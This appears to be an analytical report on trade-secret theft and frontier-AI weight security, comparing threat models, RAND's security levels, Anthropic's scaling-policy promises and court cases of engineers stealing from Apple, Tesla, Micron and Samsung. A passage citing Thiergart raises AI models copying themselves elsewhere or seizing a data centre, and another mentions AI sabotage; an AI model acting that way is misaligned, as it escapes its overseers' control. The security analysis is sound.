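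A company can make discovery more certain without waiting for prosecutors if it logs copying, checks the records of people who leave, and tells staff that it does both. None of these studies measured how much difference that makes, but the research favours certainty of discovery as a deterrent.

### When an opportunist's files reach a government

The main objection to this view is that an employee who steals for profit may later sell to a government or start working for one. Eftimiades's 2018 count gives a rough idea of how often this happens. He could identify a government body or state-owned firm as the final customer in perhaps 20 per cent of the 60 or so cases in which Chinese companies or individuals acted on their own, which is only about a dozen cases. Source code was among the things these customers often received.

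The theft of DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, shows how a private business can supply a state with trade secrets. DuPont had kept the process secret for more than 50 years, partly by letting most employees know only their own piece of it. According to a 2012 indictment, the businessman Walter Liew spent 15 years hiring people from DuPont who knew different pieces. His company allegedly received more than $12 million from a subsidiary of Pangang Group, which the Chinese government controlled. A state-controlled company could benefit from what those employees knew even if none of them had dealt with a Chinese official.

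Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Boeing, wrote to the Harbin Institute of Technology in 1979 offering to contribute to China's modernisation, so he appears to have volunteered. According to CSIS, prosecutors determined that he had acted on Chinese orders since at least that year. FBI agents found about 250,000 pages of company documents in binders under his house. An investigator who considered only how the case began would have classed him as a volunteer and missed that he had become a tasked agent.

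The objection is right about the harm, since a company cannot treat an employee's theft as a purely commercial loss just because the employee wanted money. With AI the risk may be greater than Eftimiades's fifth, because few private buyers have the computers to fully use a frontier company's secrets. The objection also weakens the argument from deterrence, since a government can offer a thief money and a safe place to live.

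It weakens the case for controls on employees much less, because a limit on what an engineer can copy works the same way whoever the buyer is. Chung's example does count against a plan built around resignations. He took documents for decades without leaving for a rival, so a company that checked only departing staff would have had no reason to check him.

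## The case for planning by the attacker's resources, whoever sends them

A company often can't tell who is likely to steal from it, though planning against spies and planning against employees both assume it can. When an employee's account starts copying files at midnight, the logs show which files were copied but not whether the employee has an offer from a rival, has taken money from a foreign official, or has lost her password to a criminal in another country. Investigators may find out later, but in the Saudi case at Twitter that took years.

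Alternatively, a company can plan without specifying who sponsors the attacker. It specifies what an attacker could bring (people, money, time, skill and access) and what it wants to protect. For example, the company might require that ten experienced hackers with a million dollars and several months be unable to copy the weights of its best model, and set a lower bar for its sales records. It could then test the plan by hiring ten experienced hackers to attempt the theft, which it could not do with an intelligence service.

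Some tools are so cheap that defenders can learn little from them about who the attacker is. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Either a teenager or an intelligence officer could buy and use one.

This approach also covers attackers that no one sent. Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that wants American AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level, argued in *Security* that companies should treat their own AI models as a new kind of insider threat, because a model might try to copy itself elsewhere or take control of a data centre. The company could still ask what access an escaped model had and what it could do with it, even though the model would be working for neither a government nor a rival firm.

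### How RAND built its security levels

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the protection needed to stop attackers at the matching step of RAND's operational capacity scale, OC1 to OC5. The researchers began by interviewing 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

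The researchers used these interviews and published sources to list 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They scored each attack's feasibility for each level of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection, roughly SL1. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needs other attacks to get them out.

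The experts commented on draft scores over several rounds and then debated them in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion. It rejected claims that known cases contradicted, such as that a group could not do something it had already done.

A defense against a particular attack belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. If an attack scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for OC3, the defense would go into SL3. Each level also includes the defenses from the levels below it. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts' help, partly so that a second defense would remain if one failed. The levels are therefore expert judgments organised by a rule, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

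The rule is cautious because it requires a defense against an attack that scores 2 just as it does against one that scores 5. But the levels don't measure how often anyone will try. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk. If an attack works one time in twenty, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 40 per cent. To estimate the number of attempts, a company has to ask who wants its secrets, which is the question that planning by resources was supposed to avoid.

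The scores also depend on whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the danger. That depends partly on the sponsor, since a criminal who breaks into a data centre risks prison, while a hacker working for a government from its own territory may risk very little. RAND's scale therefore still depends on sponsors to some extent, though much less than the other two approaches do.

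### An employee and a crime syndicate at the same level

OC3 is the weakest part of the scale because it groups dishonest employees with criminal syndicates. The two cost roughly the same to stop but require different measures, so SL3 includes the measures for both.

A company that can afford only half of SL3 gets little help in choosing which half, though this doesn't matter to a company that adopts all of it. The choice affects which attackers are stopped. Sweeping the premises for planted devices, for example, does little to stop an engineer who copies files at her own desk. If two companies each say they are halfway to SL3, one may have stopped most outside hackers and the other most dishonest employees.

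The difficulty comes from ranking all attackers on a single scale. RAND defines each level to include all the capacities of the levels below it, but an employee, ranked at OC3, may have less hacking skill than a lone professional at OC2 and still have access that a syndicate would spend months trying to get. For each attack, RAND scored the OC3 attacker best able to carry it out, so the OC3 scores together describe someone with both a syndicate's tools and an employee's access. A syndicate that bribes an employee comes close to that description, but most of the thieves in the court records do not.

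The levels are also in an awkward order, because a company that follows them will deal with professional hackers before insiders, who account for most trade secret prosecutions. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If she was right, many of them had yet to finish protecting themselves against insiders.

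RAND has a reasonable answer to part of this. Controls on insiders also stop outsiders who have taken over an employee's account or laptop, because the company's systems treat them as employees. RAND also invites companies to adapt the levels when the attackers they expect don't match a category. Even so, a company that uses the scale should report its progress against insiders and outside groups separately, since a single number can hide a serious gap in either.

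### Which attackers Anthropic promises to stop

In 2024 RAND observed that AI companies' safety frameworks often based their levels on the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic's later promises show that much depends on how a company defines those attackers.

Anthropic protects its most powerful models under what it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, listed the thieves that ASL-3 should stop and those it need not stop, sorting them mostly by resources rather than sponsor. Under that version, ASL-3 should stop government hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but it need not stop about ten private groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not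 yet found or fixed.

The current policy, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The strictest apply to AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

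| Possible thief | ASL-3, as defined in May 2025 | 2026 recommendation for AI that automates research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals, activists, terrorists and corporate spies | Included | Included |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Included | Included |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Included | Included |
| Employees who have that access or can request it | Excluded | Included, up to the chief executive |
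| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | Excluded | Included, unless a credible safety regime binds the state |

Anthropic's promise excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which the policy defines as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The definition therefore includes an engineer who has that access but no skill at hiding her tracks, while a skilled hacker in the sales department counts as a basic insider. Someone like the Coca-Cola chemist, who stole from her own projects with ordinary tools, would fall outside the promise if her projects involved model weights.

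Before May 2025, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It gave two reasons for excluding more people. First, it expected chemical and biological weapons risks to come from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a widely shared trick for defeating the safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. Second, for AI that automates research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require stolen weights.

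The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. Neither reason addresses the possibility that a foreign government uses stolen weights to catch up, which is the loss that people who plan against intelligence services care about most.

Anthropic's 2026 recommendations go much further. For AI that automates research, Anthropic wants companies to show that stealing the weights would not make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even with a top-tier state's backing. It says this would probably require roughly SL4 security. RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers, and kept SL5 for their top-priority operations. A model that could do the work of an entire AI company would surely be a top priority, so SL4 looks too low for Anthropic's goal.

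In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that the third version of the policy replaced commitments with public goals, and that Anthropic promises to make a good argument while deciding for itself what counts as one. The criticism is mostly fair, though the policy includes some outside checks. If a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research and Anthropic removes important material from its risk report, at least one external reviewer must comment publicly. Below that threshold, outside review is mostly optional.

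Version 3.4 also allows Anthropic to share its unredacted risk reports with fewer employees. The company had previously shared them with all staff who hold its regular clearance, but now it only has to share them with at least 200 employees. It gave its growth as one reason for keeping some information to a smaller group.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-day attacks. It also says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, is currently protected against these attackers. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company makes distillation and other misuse of its public products more difficult.

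In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), as updated on 19 October, Anthropic aims to make a "strong majority" of the improvements on an internal list by 1 July 2027. These should amount to a major hardening of its systems, but Anthropic says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The roadmap also calls it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic hopes to finish its goals early, but on these dates, the models that call for SL4 could arrive several months before the hardening is complete.

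Anthropic has made some progress on the most extreme measures. In May 2026, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the physical security those environments would need. It justified the project by saying that it "may, at some point in the future," be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. Its chief executive takes a less relaxed view, assuming that some spying on AI companies has already succeeded.

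### A budget with invented numbers

A company that ranks attackers by their resources still has to decide which ones to spend money defending against. That spending can be large. Anthropic, for example, expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. A simple example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on.

Suppose opportunists steal from a company in 20 per cent of years and states in 5 per cent. An opportunistic theft causes a loss of 1, and a state-directed theft causes a loss of L. The company can buy an insider programme, which mostly stops opportunists, or, at four times the yearly price, harden its systems against states. Without either, it expects to lose 0.20 a year to opportunists and 0.05L to states. Either purchase would prevent part of both losses.

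| | Insider programme | Hardening against states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | 1 | 4 |
| Cut in risk from opportunists | 60% | 20% |
| Cut in risk from states | 5% | 40% |
| Expected loss avoided each year | 0.12 + 0.0025L | 0.04 + 0.02L |
| Loss avoided per unit of cost | 0.12 + 0.0025L | 0.01 + 0.005L |

If a state-directed theft is L times as bad as an opportunistic one, hardening avoids more loss per unit of cost than the insider programme when 0.01 + 0.005L is greater than 0.12 + 0.0025L, or when L is greater than 44. When L is 10, the insider programme avoids more than twice as much loss for the same money. When L is 1,000, hardening avoids nearly twice as much.

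The 5 per cent yearly chance of a state-directed theft matters no more than L, because the comparison depends only on their product. Hardening is the better choice whenever that product is greater than 2.2. A chance of 10 per cent lowers the threshold for L to 22, and a chance of 1 per cent raises it to 220. Much of the dispute over who steals AI technology may therefore be about L. Two people who agree on how often states steal can still recommend opposite budgets if one thinks a state-directed theft would cost the company a year's profits and the other thinks it would end the United States' lead in AI.

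L also depends on whose losses count. A company that counts only its own might put L at 20 and buy the insider programme. A government that also counts the harm to everyone else might put it at 200 and want the company to harden its systems. Neither is mistaken, but the company pays for the security. Thiergart suggests that governments could close the gap with incentives, such as cheaper power for companies that reach a given security level.

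The result also depends heavily on the assumption that an insider programme cuts the risk from states by only 5 per cent. But Saudi Arabia used an employee's ordinary access at Twitter, and Yanjun Xu tried to get a GE engineer to do the same. If states often work this way, the true figure could be higher. At 10 per cent, the insider programme would avoid 0.12 + 0.005L per unit of cost, which is more than hardening does, however large L is.

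A company facing a very large L should still consider buying both. Even in this version of the example, hardening removes 40 per cent of the risk from states, and the insider programme removes only 10 per cent. The company should start with the measure that removes more risk per unit of cost, but that measure alone may not be enough protection.

None of this shows that either purchase is worth its price. That depends on how much an opportunistic theft costs. If one costs ten times the insider programme's yearly price, the programme avoids a loss of 1.2 for every 1 spent, so it pays for itself on opportunists alone. If one costs only as much as the programme does in a year, the programme pays for itself only if L exceeds 352.

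### Three questions that divide the views

People who plan against spies, against employees or by the attacker's resources disagree about what the known cases show. Many defendants in the court records were changing jobs. This may be because job-changers steal more often or only because they get caught more often, and the answer affects the 20 per cent and the 5 per cent in the example. Cases from self-driving cars, chipmaking and AI can narrow the disagreement, particularly if we can learn from them how the thieves got in as well as who received the files. Someone who plans by resources can learn from a case without knowing the sponsor, as long as the methods are clear.

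People also disagree about whether state-directed and opportunistic theft require different defenses. If the controls that stop a departing engineer also stop most of what an intelligence service would try, a company can start with those controls and decide later how much the attacker's sponsor matters. If the strongest attackers mostly use methods that those controls don't stop, the company has to choose which attackers to plan for. The answer will probably vary by control and may differ between weights and research ideas.

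The sponsor may also matter after a theft, even if it doesn't matter beforehand. A government can prosecute an engineer who stays in the country, but it needs other tools against a foreign ministry. Whom a company tells, and how quickly, may depend on who sponsored the theft. Even Anthropic's industry recommendations make an exception based on identity, since developers and states bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. A company would have to know whom it was dealing with to apply that exception.

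## Employees who took self-driving car technology from Apple, Tesla and others

The self-driving car industry is a useful first test of the three views because its engineers needed access to valuable code for their work and could choose between employers in China and the United States, much as AI engineers can now. Five cases are publicly documented in detail. Four of the engineers had joined or applied to Chinese companies or their American subsidiaries. The fifth, Anthony Levandowski, left Google's self-driving project for Uber, so his case gives some idea of what such a theft looks like without a Chinese employer.

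| Engineer | What he took or allegedly took | New or intended employer | How the company found out | Charge or claim | Sentence or status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | About 40 gigabytes of files, two circuit boards and a server | Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker | Evasive answers when he resigned, then logs and cameras | Trade secret theft, one count | Pleaded guilty in 2022, sentenced to 120 days in 2024 |
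| Jizhong Chen, Apple | About 2,000 files and 100 photographs | An unnamed Chinese company | A colleague saw him taking photographs | Trade secret theft | Case pending in February 2024 |
| Weibao Wang, Apple | The project's entire source code and five other sets of secrets | US subsidiary of an unnamed Chinese company | Log review after he left | Trade secret theft, six counts | Flew to China in 2018, indicted in 2023 |
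| Guangzhi Cao, Tesla | More than 300,000 files and directories | Xpeng's US subsidiary | Abrupt resignation, then an investigation | Civil suit over trade secrets | In dispute in May 2020 |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | About 14,000 files | Uber | Not stated in the plea announcement | Trade secret theft, 33 counts | Pleaded guilty to one count, sentenced to 18 months in 2020 |

In the week that Tesla sued Cao, it also sued four other former employees and the American start-up Zoox over methods for running warehouses, according to Reuters' *Tesla sues former employees for allegedly stealing data* (2019).

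### How Apple caught Xiaolang Zhang

Zhang designed and tested circuit boards that processed data from a car's sensors. In April 2018 he took paternity leave and travelled to China. When he returned on 30 April, he told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his sick mother, and only later in the meeting said that he would be working for Xpeng. The supervisor found him evasive and called in Apple's security staff. They took his two work phones and laptop and cut off his access that day.

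The next day Apple began checking his recent activity. The *Criminal Complaint* against Zhang, by the FBI agent Eric Proudfoot (2018), states that Zhang's activity in one technical database had produced 3,390 log entries over the weekend, compared with 1,484 in the nine months to the end of March. That is about 300 times his usual daily rate. Cameras had also recorded him entering the project's laboratories on Saturday night and leaving with a large box.

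The first interview gave Apple a reason to check its records, and by the second, on 2 May, it knew Zhang had been on the campus during his leave. He denied this at first, but changed his answer when the interviewers told him they knew, and then admitted sending the files wirelessly to his wife's laptop. Within an hour of leaving, he returned with the laptop, the server and the two circuit boards.

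Apple considered about 60 per cent of the 40 gigabytes taken "highly problematic", which explains why Fortune (2022) gives a figure of 24 gigabytes. Prosecutors based their charge on a single 25-page document, so the charge in a case like this is a poor guide to how much someone took.

Apple moved quickly once it was suspicious, but it became suspicious only because of a supervisor's hunch. The logs contained the surge on Saturday, and nobody acted on it until Tuesday. Zhang was on leave at the time, and Apple's policy did not allow him to do any of this while on leave. If Apple had suspended his access for the month, he could not have downloaded the files that weekend. He had taken the server and boards before his leave began, and the affidavit gives no indication that anyone had noticed they were missing.

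### Copying that began before the job offer

In the usual insider theft, an employee finds a new job and then starts copying. Zhang's downloads fit that sequence, but Wang's and Cao's do not. Apple hired Wang in March 2016. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets*, the indictment dates the first theft, of the project's entire source code, to about 11 August that year. Wang accepted his new job fifteen months later and then waited more than four months to tell Apple.

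After Wang's last day, 16 April 2018, Apple reviewed its logs and found that he had opened large amounts of confidential material in his final days. A review limited to those days would have missed the source code he had allegedly taken twenty months earlier. Investigators concluded that Wang had also opened Apple's information while working for his new employer, so a rival could have benefited from it before anyone searched his home.

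Cao also began copying long before any sign of an offer. Tesla's *Complaint* (2019) alleged that he backed up all the source code he could access to his personal iCloud account between March and December 2018. The first sign Tesla found of an offer from Xpeng was a message from Cao's wife on 26 November. Tesla discovered the copying in late February 2019, eleven months after it began and about seven weeks after he left.

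Tesla had restricted its most sensitive code, which it used to train the neural network in its driving software, to about 40 people. Cao was one of them, so the restriction didn't stop him. Apple had also limited access, but about 2,700 of its more than 135,000 full-time employees could open at least one of the project's databases. Restrictions like these reduce the number of people who could steal a secret, but not how much each of them could take.

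Cao admitted uploading the files but denied stealing them. His lawyers said he had made "extensive efforts" to delete them before leaving, Business Insider reported. In testimony described by TechNode (2020), he said he had thought such copying was common and that everyone at Tesla used personal devices and cloud storage for work. Tesla's written policy prohibited this. But if Cao was right about what engineers did, an upload to iCloud would not have stood out, and Tesla would have been relying on a rule it did not enforce.

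Cao may have copied the code for convenience, with no plan to give it to anyone. He began copying early, which supports this explanation. Tesla's claim that he compressed the code into smaller files in November, while looking for another job, is evidence against it. His intent makes little difference to a security team at first, since a careless engineer and a dishonest one can both arrive at a rival with the same files. Blocking personal cloud accounts on work computers would have made the uploads harder in either case.

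### Photographs that a download log cannot record

Chen had been at Apple for about six months when a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside the car project's secure workspace, according to Bloomberg's *Second China-Bound Apple Car Worker Charged With Data Theft* (2019). Chen let Apple search his personal computer. The Los Angeles Times' *Second Apple worker charged with stealing robocar data for Chinese firm* (2019) reported that he had downloaded about 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics, and had not told Apple that he had applied to a Chinese company. He said he had backed up the files as an "insurance policy" in case Apple ended his employment, according to Digital Trends.

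Download logs don't record photographs of a drawing or a screen, and employees who know that a company monitors its network may use a camera instead. In a February 2026 indictment over processor designs from Google and other companies, prosecutors alleged that three engineers did this. Google's security systems detected one woman's file transfers in August 2023, and Google cut off her access. She and her husband then began photographing hundreds of screens of confidential information from copies they had kept, including material from his employer, according to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*.

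This was much slower than copying whole files, so the detection had some value. Google also has its engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where they can't bring outside phones or computers, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*. Such rooms would make Chen's method much harder, but few companies would want their researchers to do all their work in them.

### Who left the country

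Agents searched Zhang's and Wang's homes on 27 June 2018. Wang told them he had no plans to travel, then bought a one-way ticket and flew to Guangzhou that night. He was the only one of the five to get away. Ten days after the searches, Zhang bought a last-minute ticket to China, and agents arrested him at San Jose airport after he had passed through security. Agents arrested Chen the day before his flight, according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019).

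It is less clear that the other two were fleeing. NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024) describes Zhang as trying to flee, but he had bought a return ticket. Chen had told Apple he was going to visit his sick father.

A company has little control over whether a former employee boards a plane, but it can try to recover its files first. Apple, and then the FBI, had held the laptop containing Zhang's copies for more than two months by the time he reached the airport. Zhang denied sending the data anywhere else, but Apple could not be certain that there were no other copies. In Wang's case, agents found large quantities of Apple's data at his home ten weeks after he left the company.

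Wang's case also shows how long a theft can take to become public. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) is dated 11 April 2023, nearly five years after he flew to China, so a count of public prosecutions made in 2022 would not have included him.

### Whether a government was involved

On the public record, these look like thefts by people changing jobs. None of the criminal charges was for economic espionage, and neither Proudfoot's affidavit nor the Department of Justice's account of Wang's indictment mentions an intelligence officer, a government payment or a talent programme. Tesla's complaint against Cao described a commercial motive, calling Xpeng an imitator that had hired at least five of Tesla's former driving-software engineers.

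There is also little evidence that the new employers asked for the files. Xpeng said it had no connection with Zhang's case, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022), but a guilty company would probably say the same. The evidence from Cao's case is better. Xpeng's American subsidiary gave Tesla 6,333 pages of documents under subpoena, and an initial investigation found no evidence that it had encouraged him to use Tesla's code. Tesla then demanded the subsidiary's own driving software and copies of senior executives' hard drives, which Xpeng called a fishing expedition. In May 2020 TechNode described Tesla's suspicions as mostly hypothetical, but even a full search of Xpeng's computers would not have shown whether an official had approached Cao privately.

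Levandowski's theft looks much like the others, although no Chinese company was involved. He downloaded thousands of files to his personal laptop while preparing to leave Google. In his guilty plea he admitted taking an internal progress report to benefit himself and Uber, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". Google's parent company had already received $245 million of Uber's shares in a settlement, and Uber maintained that the secrets had never reached its servers, Gizmodo reported. If ambition is enough to explain Levandowski's theft, the same behaviour by a Chinese engineer is not evidence that the Chinese government directed it.

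However, the lack of an allegation is limited evidence that no foreign government was involved, because prosecutors can convict someone of trade secret theft without looking for one and have practical reasons not to look. Proudfoot wrote that he had left out facts he did not need to establish probable cause. Zhang's plea agreement is sealed, so its terms don't settle the question either. The strongest evidence against a hidden sponsor in his case may be that prosecutors asked for only a year in prison, according to 9to5Mac. That would be surprisingly mild if they believed he was working for a foreign government.

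Suppose a government directed half of all thefts by engineers bound for Chinese companies. If investigators always uncovered and alleged its role, the chance of seeing no such allegation in four cases would be only about 6 per cent. If they did so in one in five of the thefts it directed, the chance would be about 66 per cent. These cases are therefore good evidence against frequent state direction only if investigators usually find it, and, as with hacking, nobody knows how often they do.

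### Employees who stay

The way companies caught these men also affects what we can learn from their cases. Zhang, Wang and Cao came under review, if not suspicion, because they resigned. An engineer who stayed, like Dongfan Chung at Boeing, would not have prompted a review. Chen was caught while still working at Apple, but only because of an observant colleague. An intelligence service would usually want its source inside a company to stay, so investigations prompted by resignations are least likely to find the employees it values most.

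Wang's case suggests that when someone leaves a sensitive team, checking even several months of their records may not be enough. The cases also support checking some employees who have no plans to leave. Zhang's weekend of downloading would have been easy to spot whether or not he resigned, but finding someone who copied files slowly, as Cao did, would probably require looking at where the files went as well as how many he opened.

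The engineers took code, manuals and drawings from systems they used every day. Zhang's 40 gigabytes fitted on his wife's laptop, but the weights of a frontier AI model are far larger and are easier to keep on systems that most staff never use. The cases are a better guide to the theft of algorithmic insights than to the theft of weights, and the code Tesla used to train its neural network is a close equivalent. However, they cover only what someone wrote down. Levandowski had worked on Google's cars for seven years and would have kept what he had learned even if he had deleted every file on his laptop.

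## Chipmaking secrets and firms backed by the Chinese state

As far as the public record shows, the engineers who left Apple and Tesla were moving between commercial rivals. In chipmaking, the new employer has sometimes been a company that a Chinese government paid to create. The engineer may only want a better job, and the company may only want a working product, but officials have decided that China should make that product. Such theft doesn't fit well as either state-directed or opportunistic, because the engineer behaves like an opportunist but might have had no buyer without public money. It is state-encouraged theft, and the encouragement is on a far larger scale than the grants that tempted the Coca-Cola chemist.

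### How Micron's memory designs reached UMC

Micron is the only American maker of DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. In 2015, Chinese companies could not make advanced DRAM, and China's central government had named it a national priority. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018), describes what prosecutors believed happened next.

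Stephen Chen, who ran Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, resigned in July 2015 and then joined United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese company that made chips to other firms' designs and had no advanced DRAM technology. In January 2016 UMC agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a company founded the next month with $5.65 billion from the Chinese government and state bodies. Jinhua was to provide $300 million for equipment and pay UMC $400 million as the work progressed. Chen helped negotiate the deal and took charge of the project. The partnership was public, and Taiwan's economics ministry approved it.

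Chen then hired several of his former staff. One of them, J.T. Ho, left Micron in October 2015, allegedly with files on several generations of its chips. Another, Kenny Wang, stayed at Micron until the following April and sent Ho information through a messaging app and personal email. In his last weeks, Wang allegedly downloaded more than 900 files, including a 233-page description of the full manufacturing process for one type of chip. He told Micron that he was leaving to join his family's business and signed a declaration that he had kept nothing, but he started at UMC immediately.

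UMC later admitted much of the rest of this account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's work computer. Chen then approved two off-network laptops so that staff could use the material without the IT department noticing. Wang used one of Micron's files to adjust UMC's design rules for the new memory. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC in February 2017, Wang and Ho asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. Chen became president of Jinhua that month.

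UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of trade secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charges against UMC. The fine was large for such a case, but it was only 15 per cent of $400 million, the prosecutors' lowest estimate of the secrets' value.

Taiwan's courts were lenient with the engineers. A district court had sentenced Ho, Wang and a third UMC employee to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison, according to the Taipei Times (2022). On appeal in January 2022, judges cleared the third employee and cut the other two men's sentences to one year for one and six months for the other, with probation. The newspaper reports that Wang received the longer term, while TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022), a summary of the same ruling,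 reports that Ho did.

### What the judge found unproven about Jinhua

The American government had already punished Jinhua in 2018, when the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell it controlled equipment. Jinhua's $6 billion plant was within months of full-scale production at the time, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, which reprints a Bloomberg report. The listing stopped Jinhua from buying chipmaking machines, and American and European suppliers and engineers left the city.

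The criminal case took more than five years longer. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, federal judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of conspiracy and economic espionage. She found that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated the Micron data it allegedly received through UMC, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

Chesney's finding was narrow. It didn't affect UMC's admissions, and she didn't dispute that the Chinese state funded Jinhua. She gave her ruling orally, and the one-page written order contains no substantive reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether she doubted that the secrets reached Jinhua or that Jinhua knew where they came from. None of the three individual defendants appeared in the San Francisco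 court, which probably made the prosecutors' job harder.

Most of the indictment's evidence of government involvement was public. It describes the funding, the state-owned shareholders, and an October 2016 tour of California in which the mayors of two Chinese cities visited chip equipment makers with Chen. Other officials attended a recruiting fair to show their support. The indictment doesn't describe an official asking anyone for Micron's files. Wang read news articles about China's support for DRAM while preparing to leave Micron, so he could see what his files were worth without anyone telling him.

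A similar prosecution failed in July 2026, when the Department of Justice dropped its case against Pangang a week into the trial without explanation, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Pangang, a state-owned group, had allegedly bought DuPont's process for making white pigment from Walter Liew, whom a jury convicted in 2014. In both cases, American prosecutors held the supplier of the secrets liable but not the state-backed company that allegedly received them.

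State-backed companies may have avoided direct involvement in the thefts, or proof of their involvement may be in China, where American investigators cannot collect it. A security team does not need to determine which is true, because in either case counting convictions reveals much more about the engineers and go-betweens than about the buyer who made the theft worthwhile for them.

### South Korean engineers and Chinese memory

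The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix have lost technology in a similar way. The most important recipient is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a chipmaker in Hefei widely described as state-backed. In 2025, prosecutors charged ten people with leaking Samsung's methods to CXMT. South Korean authorities say the leak helped China progress towards making high-bandwidth memory, a critical component of AI computing, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026).

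| Defendant | Recipient | Latest known outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim, formerly of Samsung | CXMT | Six years and four months in prison and a fine of 200 million won, after a retrial in April 2026 |
| Jeon, formerly of Samsung | CXMT | Five years, cut from seven on appeal in autumn 2026 |
| Choi, formerly an executive at Samsung and SK Hynix | Chengdu Gaozhen, which he founded | On trial, with the 14th hearing in September 2025 |
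| Former SK Hynix employee, unnamed | Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit | 18 months, upheld in August 2026 |

Much of the CXMT case concerns Samsung's recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM. In September 2016, a Samsung engineer named Park allegedly copied the specifications by hand onto 12 pages and carried them out of the building, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. Park is now the subject of an Interpol notice. Jeon, who used the recipe at CXMT, received about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million), including stock options, from the company over six years.

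Jeon also testified that CXMT's chief executive at the time summoned him and other Korean employees in late 2016 and demanded all the Samsung recipes and equipment information they had. According to Jeon, the executive threatened to report them to the South Korean government if they refused, and claimed to have contacts who could check whether the material was really Samsung's.

If this is true, the employees' boss put them under the kind of pressure usually associated with an intelligence service. But Jeon had reasons to shift the blame. He denied the charges throughout his first trial and admitted them only on appeal, where the judges gave him credit for his testimony in a related case.

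Kim's sentence has changed twice. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that he received seven years in February 2025 and six on appeal, before the Supreme Court ordered the retrial. Prosecutors had sought 20 years. Both sides could still appeal the April ruling.

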